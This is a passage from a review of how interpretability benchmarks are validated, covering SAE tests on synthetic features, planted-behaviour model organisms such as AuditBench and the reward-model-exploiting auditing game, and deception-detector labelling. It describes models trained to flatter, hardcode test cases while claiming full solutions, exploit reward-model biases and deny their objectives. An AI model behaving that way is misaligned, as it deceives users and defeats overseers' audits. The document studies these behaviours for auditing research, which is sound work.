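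In the soft-frozen baseline, the latents start at random directions and must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with them. In Gemma-2-2b's 2,304 dimensions, the chance that any of 73,728 such latents could come to point along a given feature is less than 10⁻³¹⁵. Yet random baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing with a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts.

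The paper's claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is slightly overstated, since trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Still, the gaps are small considering how little the baselines could learn. The planted-feature experiments show that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an SAE has recovered the planted features, and the baseline results raise the same doubt about other scores. Neither result estimates how many features an SAE recovers from a language model.

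### Too few active latents

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows one way an SAE can reconstruct its inputs well with incorrect features. If L0, the average number of latents the SAE activates per input, is lower than the number of features that are actually active, the SAE can reduce its error by mixing features that tend to occur together. L0 is therefore not a free choice between better reconstruction (more latents) and easier reading (fewer latents), as researchers often treat it.

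Suppose two perpendicular features, P and Q, have strength 1 whenever they fire. Q fires together with P in 30% of samples and alone in 10%, and the SAE can use only one latent per sample. If the latent for Q points exactly along Q, the SAE misses P whenever both fire, so the average squared error is 0.30. If the latent points halfway between P and Q, it reconstructs the pair perfectly but misses half of Q's squared length when Q fires alone, so the error is 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05. Training therefore favours the mixed latent, and more data won't change that.

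Chanin and Garriga-Alonso planted five features, of which two were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five exactly. They started another SAE from the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8. One feature was positively correlated with the other four, and training mixed some of it into each of their latents. When they made the correlations negative, training mixed in a negative amount of that feature instead. They suggest that a latent for French poetry might likewise contain a small negative amount of "Harry Potter" because the two rarely occur together.

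In a larger example with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the planted features and limited to the same L0. Researchers who relied on plots of reconstruction against sparsity, a standard way to compare architectures, would therefore reject the correct dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the training error.

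Setting L0 too high also causes mixing, but in the paper's example it left many latents correct, whereas setting it too low affected every latent. When L0 changed during training, SAEs whose L0 started too high and came down to 11 learned the right features, while those whose L0 started too low stayed partly wrong.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for it indirectly by measuring how much an SAE's latents overlap, since latents that mix in the same features should overlap more. In Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and probing worked best near the same point. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The measure is better at ruling out low values than at finding the right one, because overlap in one Gemma layer was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values.

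### Matching Pursuit and superposition noise

Matching Pursuit SAEs can reconstruct activations from accidental overlaps between directions. A standard SAE compares each latent's direction with the whole activation to determine whether the latent fires. Matching Pursuit picks the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on the remainder. With thousands of latents to choose from, one will usually overlap slightly with any remainder, even if the feature it represents is absent.

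By a rough calculation, the best-fitting of 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions removes about 2% of a random remainder's squared length. In 256 dimensions, where random directions overlap more, the best one removes about 6%. After 25 picks, a random dictionary would remove roughly 40% of the original squared length in 768 dimensions and nearly 80% in 256.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested how overlap affects trained SAEs by varying the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, and so more overlap, every architecture except Matching Pursuit SAEs explained less of the variance. Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more, but their MCC and F1 fell. Without planted features, the rise in explained variance would have looked like an improvement.

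### Testing the tests

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin's 2026 audit, uses planted features to test the scores researchers apply to language-model SAEs. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, covering five architectures at seven levels of sparsity. He added three deliberately damaged SAEs and an oracle whose 4,096 latents exactly matched the first 4,096 planted features. He checked whether three scores from SAEBench, the standard test suite, ranked the trained SAEs in the same order as MCC or F1.

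Sparse probing trains a classifier to detect a feature from only k latents. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) removes the N latents that matter most for detecting one of four sibling features and checks whether detection of that feature worsens more than detection of the other three. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) trains a classifier on data where two features always occur together, removes the N latents most associated with the unwanted one, and measures how much of the resulting bias disappears.

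In the table, +1 means that the two scores put the SAEs in the same order and −1 means the opposite order.

| Score | Setting | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | k = 1 | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| Sparse probing, single features | k = 16 | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features | k = 16 | +0.82 | +0.46 |
| TPP | N = 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
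| TPP | N = 500 | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | N = 10 | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR | N = 100 | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR | N = 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

The single features in these rows all come from the first 4,096, and the combinations include features from outside that group.

Sparse probing tracks MCC reasonably well but F1 much less reliably. Chanin accepts agreement with either metric because the two measure different aspects of quality. TPP at N = 500 would pass this lenient standard. At its usual setting of N = 10, TPP is unrelated to MCC and tends to rank SAEs in the opposite order to F1. SCR's correlation is positive at small N and becomes negative as N grows.

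SCR has a problem even at N = 10, where the oracle scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. This is plausibly because the test removes ten latents. When one latent carries the whole unwanted feature, the other nine must carry something else, perhaps information the classifier needs. An SAE that spreads the feature over ten latents would lose less of that information.

One of the damaged SAEs shows that sparse probing can't detect shuffled output directions. The right latents still fire at the right times, but the SAE reconstructs nonsense. When Chanin damaged a Gemma SAE this way, its sparse probing score only fell from 0.858 to 0.857, while its SCR fell from 0.208 to about zero. Sparse probing doesn't use the output directions, and MCC uses only those. The two metrics presumably agree across trained SAEs because training ties the two halves of an SAE together, so they may not agree for a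 method that learns the halves separately.

Evidence that doesn't depend on planted features also counts against SCR and TPP. At N = 500, both scores fell during SAE training on Gemma-2-2b, so an SAE near the start of training would appear better than a finished one. SCR also fell at N = 10 for the two BatchTopK SAEs that Chanin followed. He recommends against using either score.

Across three variants of the synthetic data, SCR's correlation with MCC at N = 10 ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. Each figure is imprecise because there were only five trained SAEs per variant. Two other popular scores, one using written descriptions of latents and the other using edits to facts about cities, can't be tested this way because the synthetic features have no meaning.

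### Which features should a small SAE learn?

The audit's SAEs have 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, so they can't give every feature a latent. Chanin assumes that they learn roughly the 4,096 features that fire most often. He treats the other 12,288 as a negative control, meaning that a good metric shouldn't give an SAE a higher score for detecting them.

The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. Features just before and after it fire at almost the same rate, and nothing in training depends on where it falls. It also splits the lowest level of the trees, so the list includes only 1,408 of the 8,192 features at that level.

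Training also doesn't necessarily give each latent one feature. Consider a parent with four children, all perpendicular and of strength 1. Whenever the parent fires, exactly one child fires too, and each child is equally common. Suppose the SAE has only one latent for the whole family. If the latent points along the parent, it misses the child every time, for a squared error of 1. If it points along the parent plus a quarter of each child, the error is

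(3/4)² + 3 × (1/4)² = 0.75

Training therefore pushes the latent toward the mixture, whose cosine similarity with the parent is only 0.89. The latent then includes features that are not on the list, even though the parent is. The SynthSAEBench paper says that training pushes SAEs narrower than the model to mix features, and describes this as the problem that better architectures should solve.

This weakens the negative controls more than the rest of the audit. TPP at N = 10 correlated with MCC at +0.42 on groups of features outside the list, compared with −0.03 on groups inside it. Chanin takes this to mean that the score picks up mixing between the two groups. But if a better SAE carries some information about features outside the list, a positive correlation there isn't necessarily a fault. In two of the data variants, sparse probing also correlated positively with MCC on features outside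 the list, at +0.67 and +0.73. Chanin attributes this to a classifier being able to detect those features through latents for related ones.

The main correlations depend less on the assumption, because an SAE that perfectly learned a different set of 4,096 features would still have an MCC of 1. The cutoff is also unlikely to explain the oracle's poor SCR result, since every feature in the SCR tests was on the list and had its own latent. A builder can check the assumption directly by finding the planted feature closest to each latent and counting how many of these features are among the first 4,096.

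### The circularity argument

If researchers design both the data and the SAE around the same idea of what a feature is, a good score may only show that the two designs agree. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) makes this worry precise by examining the region of activation space in which each latent fires. For a latent to respond to one concept alone, its region has to match the shape of that concept in the activations. Each SAE architecture allows only regions of certain shapes, so choosing an architecture means assuming that concepts have those shapes.

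A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary. If a model encodes "small", "medium" and "large" as lengths 1, 2 and 3 along the same direction, one latent can fire for "large" and another for both "medium" and "large", but no latent can fire for "medium" alone. TopK latents compete, so they can separate concepts that point at different angles even where a flat boundary can't. But TopK activates the same number of latents for every input, which doesn't suit a model where one concept needs one dimension and another needs five.

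What counts as recovering a concept depends on how concepts are assumed to be represented. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) contrasts two ways to represent a concept that forms a curve, such as the circle of weekdays. If concepts are directions, an SAE succeeds when a small group of latents spans the space containing the curve, whereas if concepts are points, a method succeeds when its dictionary entries are landmarks along the curve. MCC is designed for planted directions and would have no natural way to score landmarks.

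SynthSAEBench therefore favours any method that treats features as directions over one designed for curves. It may also favour some direction-based SAEs over others, because the leading architecture changes with the data:

| Planted data | Best recovery among the SAEs tested |
|---|---|
| Independent features in 100 dimensions | TopK |
| SynthSAEBench, with trees and correlations | Matryoshka |
| SynthSAEBench, with widely varying feature strengths | Standard (L1), by MCC |

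Matryoshka SAEs learn general features first, which helps when the data consists of trees with general features at the top. On independent data, they were among the three architectures that recovered almost nothing in the easier version. The two datasets also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the trees caused Matryoshka's lead on SynthSAEBench. A cleaner test would be to remove the trees from SynthSAEBench, keep everything else the same, and check whether Matryoshka still wins.

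The same problem arises for SpaDE, an SAE that Hindupur and colleagues designed for concepts with curved boundaries and different numbers of dimensions. They report that it finds concepts other SAEs miss. By their own argument, it should do so on data built with those two properties, so their tests on real activations are stronger evidence.

### Failure on favourable data

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's point about SynthSAEBench as a lower-bound test answers the circularity argument. A method's failure is more informative when the benchmark shares its assumptions, even though a success is less impressive.

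The reply is sound as long as the synthetic data is favourable to the SAE in every respect that matters. An SAE might fail on synthetic data because the directions overlap more than they do in a real model, or because the features it misses are too rare to matter. The 100-dimensional results have both weaknesses. A builder who relies on the reply should therefore check that the SAE still fails when the directions overlap less and the rare features are more common.

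It also applies only to methods that assume features are straight directions. Data built from straight directions doesn't favour a dictionary of landmarks on curves, so a poor score on that data is little evidence of how the method would do on a model with curved features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso go further and conclude that the bottleneck is SAE architectures and training, not the hypothesis that features are directions. Their results show that SAEs would have trouble even if the hypothesis were true, so researchers can't blame every failure on curved features. But a language model could also have curved features, and then SAEs would face both problems. Data with only straight directions can't show how much each problem contributes to SAE failures.

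The lower-bound argument also doesn't show that the method that wins on synthetic data will win on language models. As evidence that it will, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that SynthSAEBench reproduces several patterns seen with language models, including Matryoshka's good scores despite poor reconstruction. But the language-model scores come from SAEBench, and Chanin later advised against using two of its metrics after auditing them. The agreement on sparse probing is more convincing because that metric did best in the audit, although the audit tested it partly on SynthSAEBench.

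Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that future work build generators on rival hypotheses and compare how SAEs train on each with how they train on language models. This could rule out a generator if SAEs trained on it behave unlike those trained on language models. Confirming a generator would be harder, because very different generators can produce the same behaviour. For example, features mix both in a model with five planted directions and in one with 16,384, so finding the same mixing in a language model wouldn't show which of the two it resembles.

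## Language models with planted behaviours

Fine-tuning a real language model avoids artificial activations, but the builder no longer knows what the activations contain. The answer key is usually a single claim that the model has the behaviour it was trained to have. An entry might read "always flatters the user", and a judge, typically another language model, decides whether an investigator's description matches it.

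Anyone can test that claim by prompting the model, so it is easier to check than a list of features, but prompting doesn't show what is inside the model.

### How AuditBench plants and checks a behaviour

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 models with hidden behaviours. They trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to play PRISM-4, an assistant from a fictional company called Nexus Research. Each model has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or hardcoding the test cases of impossible programming problems and presenting the result as a complete solution.

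The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. Transcript distillation trained the model on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. Synthetic document fine-tuning trained it on 40,000 documents describing fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. The models often confessed when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to. They used either supervised fine-tuning on answers with the confession edited out, or Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also penalised the original confessions. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two planting methods and the two methods of suppressing confessions gave 56 models.

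For each behaviour, a language model wrote 50 scenarios meant to bring it out, and a classifier scored the responses to check that the behaviour was present. All 56 models showed their behaviour more strongly than the untrained Llama did. A second test, with 50 prompts not used in training, confirmed that the models now confessed far less often.

The first test used the pipeline that produced the training conversations, but without the borderline scenarios. It therefore shows that the behaviour appears where the builders expected it, but can't show where else it appears.

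The researchers also interpret the early confessions as a sign that the models were aware of their behaviours. A simpler explanation for the document-trained models is that they were repeating what they had read, since the documents state outright that PRISM-4 has the behaviour. Before the training against confessions, all of these models confessed frequently, while most of the models trained on conversations didn't do so reliably.

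To compare auditing tools, the researchers gave each one to an investigator agent, a language model that could also chat with the target. The agent made ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any of them matched the key. This works like recall, because wrong guesses were not penalised. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which had the target continue many text openings without chat formatting. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% on document-trained models with supervised training against confessions, and 22.2% on conversation-trained models with KTO.

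### An organism with an objective

Marks and colleagues (2025) had earlier trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, which grade responses during training, and to hide this. The answer key for this model is more ambitious because it specifies an objective. Three of the four human teams that investigated the model found that objective.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the auditing game model from Llama 3.3 70B in the same three stages as the original. The model first trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study that described 52 biases of reward models, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes or for unnecessary decimal places. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trained it to favour, in each pair of responses, the one that exploited more biases. This stage used 46 of the biases and held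 out five. The last stage taught the model to deny its objective, which matches the remaining bias, a penalty for admitting that training flaws affect a model's behaviour.

The main check was whether the model would also exploit the five held-out biases. It did so more often after DPO, which suggests that it had learned something more general than 46 separate habits. But the documents used in the first stage of training had already described all five biases. A model that does whatever those documents describe would pass the same check without having any objective concerning reward models.

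It is also harder to get information about the biases from the replication than from the original model. Marks and colleagues got such information in 1.2% of samples by having their model write the user's side of a conversation, and in 11.4% by having it complete a text about the assistant in the third person. Both techniques almost never worked on the replication after the last stage.

### A behaviour weaker, narrower or broader than the key

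A key that simply lists a behaviour treats a model that shows it constantly and one that shows it occasionally as the same. Suppose an investigator sends four prompts that should trigger the behaviour. If the expression rate is r, the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − r)⁴

If a model shows a planted behaviour at a rate of 0.9, the chance of seeing it at least once in four independent responses is over 99.9%, but at a rate of 0.2 the chance is 59%. A tool would therefore look better when tested on the first model than on the second. Szablewski and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks mostly don't match expression rates across the versions they compare. AuditBench's gap between 51.3% and 22.2% may therefore partly reflect how often the models show their behaviours, as well as how hard those behaviours are to detect.

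The planted behaviour can also be narrower than its description in the answer key. The replication team trained another version of the sycophancy model by supervised fine-tuning on the high-scoring responses, and that version didn't generalise to the held-out biases. "Exploits the biases of reward models" is therefore too broad a description of it. An investigator who reported a collection of specific habits would be more accurate than the key but might get less credit.

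Sometimes the behaviour is broader than the training data suggests. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studies, among others, models whose training data contained only risky financial advice, bad medical advice or encouragement of extreme sports. These models also behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. An answer key that listed only the financial advice would omit the more worrying part of what the first model learned. Minder and colleagues knew about the effect, so they reserved their top grades for answers that included it.

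Models also have behaviours that nobody planted. AuditBench did not remove the quirks that Llama already had, and it acknowledges that an agent may find a real problem that wasn't planted, for which the benchmark gives no credit.

### A side effect that passed the first checks

After training the first version of their models, the AuditBench team used a language model to search 11,060 investigation transcripts for behaviours they hadn't planted. The search showed that in 20.3% of the transcripts, the model under investigation continued past the end of its answer and invented the user's reply. All but five of these 2,240 transcripts came from models trained with KTO.

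Sheshadri and colleagues traced this to a bug in the data. On average, 11.2% of the KTO training pairs had a user's message in place of the assistant's response, and all of these pairs were among the examples that the training rewarded. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran every experiment in the paper. In the worst model, the share of flagged responses fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining flags were false alarms.

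Until then, an investigator who correctly reported that a model wrote its users' messages would have got no credit. The bug could also have affected the comparison between tools, because one of them works by making the target write user messages. The tests for the planted behaviour and for confessions were not designed to catch this kind of fault. The team found it only by using a model to help them read what investigators had seen.

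The team tested three of the retrained models further and found smaller side effects. The models kept 95.4% of the base model's performance on instruction-following tests. They sometimes invented facts, such as the number of parameters in PRISM-4, or drifted off topic. The researchers consider this normal for narrow fine-tuning, which is reasonable. But these are still differences from the base model that a good method might detect.

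### Are the organisms "fried"?

A 2026 research note from Arcadia Alignment, *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, argues that planting a behaviour often damages the rest of the model. It compares several public collections of model organisms with their base models. Most of the organisms did well on MMLU, a general knowledge test, but they followed instructions less well and had less consistent preferences than their base models. One AuditBench model used its thinking blocks correctly only 56% of the time, compared with 100% for its base model.

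The note reports that training data leaked into the outputs of AuditBench's second set of models, which are based on Qwen 3 14B. The name PRISM-4 or Nexus appeared in 15.2% of 18,584 completions sampled from the document-trained models in this set, although the models had not been told that they were PRISM-4. When asked what had inspired the author of a book, the flattery model said that the author was inspired by PRISM-4's habit of offering personalised praise.

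The researchers examined 300 of these leaks and judged 41% to be unrelated to the prompt. About half of those also stated the hidden behaviour as if it were a documented fact. If the sample is representative, about 0.152 × 0.41 × 0.5 ≈ 3% of all completions gave away the answer in reply to an unrelated prompt. At that rate, an investigator who read 50 random completions would have nearly an 80% chance of seeing at least one. The rate presumably varies between models, so some would be easier to investigate than others.

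An AuditBench author replied that the team had trained the Qwen models without reasoning, in a new chat format that had no thinking tags, and that this probably explained the broken thinking. The team had hardly used these models, and its main results came from Llama. Another commenter supported this explanation, having seen similar training badly damage the reasoning of a larger Qwen model.

A third commenter objected to the word "fried" because perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, is a questionable test for chat models, and because the drops on MMLU were small. One might also expect models trained to be poetic or flattering to follow precise instructions less well. The commenter thought the planted quirks were too conspicuous for testing auditors, but that the models were otherwise mostly fine.

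These objections weaken the claim of general damage, but they mostly don't explain the leaks, because a missing thinking tag wouldn't make a model talk about PRISM-4. The 15.2% figure still applies only to the Qwen models. There is indirect evidence of something similar in the Llama models. The tool that had them continue raw text succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with supervised training against confessions. Sheshadri and colleagues link this success to the format of the training data.

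Models trained on conversations can also leak clues to their planted behaviour. One AuditBench behaviour is giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, an AI company. When a tool made the target model write user messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This prompted the agent to test how the model treated people from different companies, and the agent identified the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs.

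### Finding the training data instead of the behaviour

In each of these cases, the answer key describes the behaviour correctly, and the method deserves credit for identifying it. But the method may have succeeded by finding traces of the training data, which might not be present in a model that acquired the same behaviour another way.

In a comment on the Arcadia note, a small team of independent researchers described a method that searches directly for such remains. They have the organism complete many short openings, then compare the perplexity of each completion under the organism and under a trusted reference model. Suppose a passage about PRISM-4 has a perplexity of 40 under the reference model and 4 under the organism, while a passage about gardening has perplexities of 12 and 11. The first passage ranks near the top because its perplexity is much lower under the organism. The method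 does not require a guess about what the behaviour might be.

The researchers report that revealing completions often appeared among the top 10 or top 100 for many public organisms, sometimes as verbatim training examples. In a manuscript they were still revising, they report that an investigator given this list on AuditBench succeeded 73% of the time on average, more than with any other tool tested so far, and nearly always on the document-trained models. They conclude that future deceptive models wouldn't leak in this way, so high scores on leaky organisms could mislead people about which tools work.

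The remains also show up in activations. Minder and colleagues ran 10,000 random web texts through each organism and its base model and recorded the activations at the first five tokens in the middle layer. They averaged the difference at each position,

δ = average of (organism's activation − base model's activation)

and translated δ into words. They also added it to the organism's activations while the model wrote. For a model trained on false facts about cakes, δ yielded words such as "culinary", and adding it turned a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist into something like a baking manual. The web texts had been chosen without regard to baking.

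An agent with this information and five questions to each model identified the general aim of the fine-tuning in 91% of 33 organisms. Without the information, an agent with 50 questions did so in 39%. Grades ran from 1 to 5, and identifying the general aim required at least a 2. For the false-fact organisms, naming the topic was enough to earn a 2, so an agent could succeed by reporting that the model had trained on baking advice, without noticing that the advice was wrong. The agent reached a grade of 4 on only 30% of organisms.

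The difference δ sometimes contains more than a trace of the training topic. One model organism acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences. The words recovered from its δ included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", so the method found the preference itself.

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its error by always being slightly prepared for baking. To test this, they replaced the part of the organism's activation that lies along δ with the base model's:

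new activation = P·h_base + (I − P)·h_organism

where h is an activation, P projects onto δ and I leaves a vector unchanged. All three models they tested then predicted the fine-tuning documents less well. Two of them also predicted ordinary web text better, as expected if δ was a form of overfitting. The third, a Gemma model, didn't, possibly because fine-tuning had changed its activations so much that any replacement was disruptive.

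Mixing ordinary web text into the training data mostly removed the traces. Even one web text for every ten fine-tuning documents clearly reduced them. In one small Llama model, though, the mixing also weakened the false beliefs. Broad fine-tuning, such as the kind that produces a chat model, left little or no trace. This is the main reason to doubt that narrowly fine-tuned model organisms are realistic substitutes for broadly fine-tuned models.

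It can be hard to tell whether a finding is just a trace of the training documents. In the replicated sycophancy model, an SAE latent fired when the model exploited many of its biases, for example when it recommended films or encouraged people to vote. The latent also fired on the training documents that described those biases. The replication team concludes that the model had linked its behaviours through a common mechanism, but the latent may respond to material from the documents wherever it occurs. In the original Llama, the same latent fired mainly on technical and scientific text. Suppressing the latent would show whether the behaviours depend on it.

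### The Model Organism Lottery

If training leaves traces, how a builder plants a behaviour could matter as much as the behaviour itself. Szablewski and colleagues tested this with 61 models based on OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B, using the three behaviours introduced earlier: false facts about cakes, a preference for Italian food and a fixation on submarines.

Three of their training methods train a finished chat model further, using transcript distillation, synthetic documents or DPO. Using each method with and without an equal amount of unrelated data gives six variants. The seventh, integrated DPO, repeats the DPO stage of OLMo's original training with part of the data changed to favour the behaviour. This is meant to resemble how a model might pick up a quirk during normal development.

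A variant that shows its behaviour more often is easier to identify, so the researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the expression rates matched. On held-out prompts, nearly all variants were within six percentage points of the integrated version in their family. The exceptions were the OLMo cake models trained on documents, whose rates were slightly lower. The team also checked whether an investigator could guess the behaviour from ordinary outputs. The behaviour was too easy to guess in the OLMo submarine models trained on documents, so the team left those models out of the main results.

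They then tried to recover the behaviours with activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and its variant, the Jacobian lens. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations in plain language. In most cases, the most and least readable variants in a family differed substantially. The ranking of training methods by readability also changed between behaviours, between tools and sometimes between base models. Integrated DPO ranked most consistently, and models trained with it were usually among the hardest to read with activation oracles and steering.

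The largest drop came from distillation. The team trained a student model on each variant's responses, starting from the other base model, and matched the student's expression rate to the variant's. The table gives the average share of correct identifications with activation oracles.

| Models | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| Trained directly, all methods | 41.1% |
| Trained directly, integrated DPO only | 10.8% |
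| Students, all trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Students of transcript-distilled teachers | 28.9% |
| Students of document-trained teachers | 21.7% |
| Students of teachers given DPO after normal training | 6.0% |
| Students of integrated DPO teachers | 4.8% |

The researchers suggest that ordinary model organisms are easy to read partly because their training data is stylistically odd. A student model sees only its teacher's normal responses, so it learns the behaviour without the odd style. They didn't test this explanation directly, but it fits evidence that other methods pick up traces of training data.

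Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect on the accuracy of activation oracles. In eight comparisons on OLMo models, it clearly lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Among the student models, it lowered accuracy by an average of 17.4 percentage points when the teacher was transcript-distilled and raised it by an average of 9.8 points when the teacher was document-trained.

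This seems to contradict Minder and colleagues, but the experiments differ. Minder and colleagues let the strength of the planted beliefs vary, so weaker beliefs may explain some of the reduction they saw. Weaker beliefs can't explain all of it, because two of the three models lost much of the trace with only a small loss of belief. Minder and colleagues also tested mixing only on document-trained models, while most of the lottery's variants were trained in other ways. A builder can't assume that mixing makes an organism a harder or more realistic test, and should measure its effect in each case.

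Regenerating the submarine data with a language model generally made the behaviour harder to recover at the same expression rate. Shuffling the training data made little difference, but the team tried this only on the cake models, which were already hard to interpret. Most of the better results also depended on comparing the model organism with its base model. For Italian food, activation oracles did about equally well on every variant without that comparison, but their results differed greatly between variants with it.

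The models have only about a billion parameters, and the behaviours are harmless. A larger model that hides a dangerous behaviour might respond differently to the same training methods. The integrated version changes only one stage of training. The students always have a different base model from their teachers, so distillation and the change of model could both have contributed to the drop. The study is strong evidence that readability can vary widely at the same expression rate, but weak evidence about which training method best imitates a real problem.

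### An unrepresentative organism or a wrong key?

The lottery results mainly reflect unrepresentative model organisms, since correcting the answer key wouldn't have removed the large differences between variants. Using several organisms for each behaviour would at least show how much the results vary.

The study provides much less evidence about wrong answer keys. Even when variants are matched on how often they express the planted behaviour, one might have learned a broader habit than the others, such as a general preference for Mediterranean food. An investigator who reported the broader habit would be marked wrong, and the variant would seem harder to interpret than it was. Szablewski and colleagues acknowledge that matching variants on trigger prompts doesn't remove every difference in behaviour.

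An accuracy of 16.3% doesn't show whether the answer key is wrong or the variants are hard to interpret, but the rejected answers could help. If several tools give the same rejected description of a variant and new prompts confirm it, the key is wrong for that variant. If the rejected answers have nothing in common, the variant is probably hard to interpret with those tools.

The AuditBench models consistently invented user messages, and the answer key was wrong not to list this behaviour. The key also omitted the leaked passages about PRISM-4, and these passages made the listed behaviour easier to find than it would be in an ordinary model.

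### Labels that depend on beliefs or intentions

Some answer keys attribute desires or beliefs to a model, as well as behaviours. AuditBench describes one model as secretly wanting the user to become attached to it, and another as hiding messages in its output only when it believes it is generating synthetic data. Testing the first model in different scenarios can show that it steers conversations towards emotional connection, but this doesn't establish that it wants anything.

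Strategic deception occurs when a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. Testing a detector for it requires examples known to be deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have such examples, because the label depends on what the model believes and what it is trying to do.

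One example is a model trained to answer incorrectly when the user is called Alice. The model has probably learned a reflex and isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. If a benchmark labels these answers as deception, a detector that responds only to deliberate deception will miss all of them and score badly, even though it works as intended. A detector that picks up the reflex will score well but may be useless against a model that plans its deception.

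Changing the situation can help distinguish an attempt to mislead from a learned reflex. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining gets the door opened. Similarly, someone could tell the model that Alice already has the correct answers in front of her. If the model was trying to mislead her, it would have a reason to change its approach, whereas a reflexive response would probably stay the same.

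A label of dishonesty is less certain when the model may be role-playing. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, the model is a Secret Service agent who guards a facility under the White House and has reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. MASK would count the answer as dishonest. When Smith and colleagues asked four models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use, three rated most kinds of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real applications. Smith and colleagues note that asking the question may have made the models more likely to doubt the prompts.

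A prompt may also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. A benchmark that labels "I am Qwen" as a lie assumes that the model still believes it is Gemini, which may be false.

One way around these problems is to use only cases in which the model writes out a plan to deceive before answering, which are usually clear to label. But a detector could then score well just by recognising text about deception, and it might fail on a model that didn't write its plan down. Another way is to look for any statement that the model knows to be false, whatever its purpose. This avoids having to judge intention but still requires knowing what the model believes.

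Smith and colleagues had hoped that fine-tuning would provide the missing labels, since a builder could plant a belief in a model and then train it to lie about that belief. They now doubt that this avoids the problem. Ordinary fine-tuning on lies may only teach the model to give false answers by reflex. Training on synthetic documents doesn't always implant the belief, especially if it is implausible. One can only tell whether it worked by questioning and testing the model, as one would with a model that had no planted belief.

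Training a model to hide a planted belief makes it harder to check whether the model holds that belief, because it no longer states it when asked. The most promising option researchers describe is to plant a belief that affects other behaviour. One model trained this way acts on a belief about the user's gender but won't reveal it. Researchers can check whether the belief affects the model's advice as expected, although the model could still be acting as if the belief were true without holding it.

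## Checking the answer key before scoring any method

A builder can find many wrong entries in an answer key by experimenting on the model organism before scoring any method on it. The seven checks below are ordered roughly from least to most work. The order also matters because a network that fails an early check can still pass a later one.

### 1. Confirm the behaviour, and its absence elsewhere

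The first check is whether the model's behaviour matches the answer key. For a network trained on a task, this means measuring its accuracy on new inputs. For a language model with a planted behaviour, it means measuring how often the model shows that behaviour on trigger prompts and on ordinary prompts, and doing the same for the base model.

Poor accuracy makes any answer key taken from the data less reliable, because the network can't be following the data's rule on the inputs it gets wrong. Accuracy matters less when the builder measures the key on the trained network. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues could use a time-series classifier with an F1 of only 0.63 because their key records how much the classifier's output changes when they remove part of the input, which is well defined even if the prediction is wrong.

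Absence is harder to confirm than presence. If a behaviour appears in none of n ordinary responses, its true rate could still be as high as about

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

at the usual 95% confidence level. Fifty clean responses therefore leave room for a rate of about 6%, and it takes 300 to bring the limit down to 1%.

This check has to come first because later checks may miss a failure that it would catch. For example, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, fitted an algorithm for a sentence-completion task to small language models that had never learned the task. However, passing this check doesn't show how the model produces the behaviour.

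### 2. Look for other rules that give the same outputs

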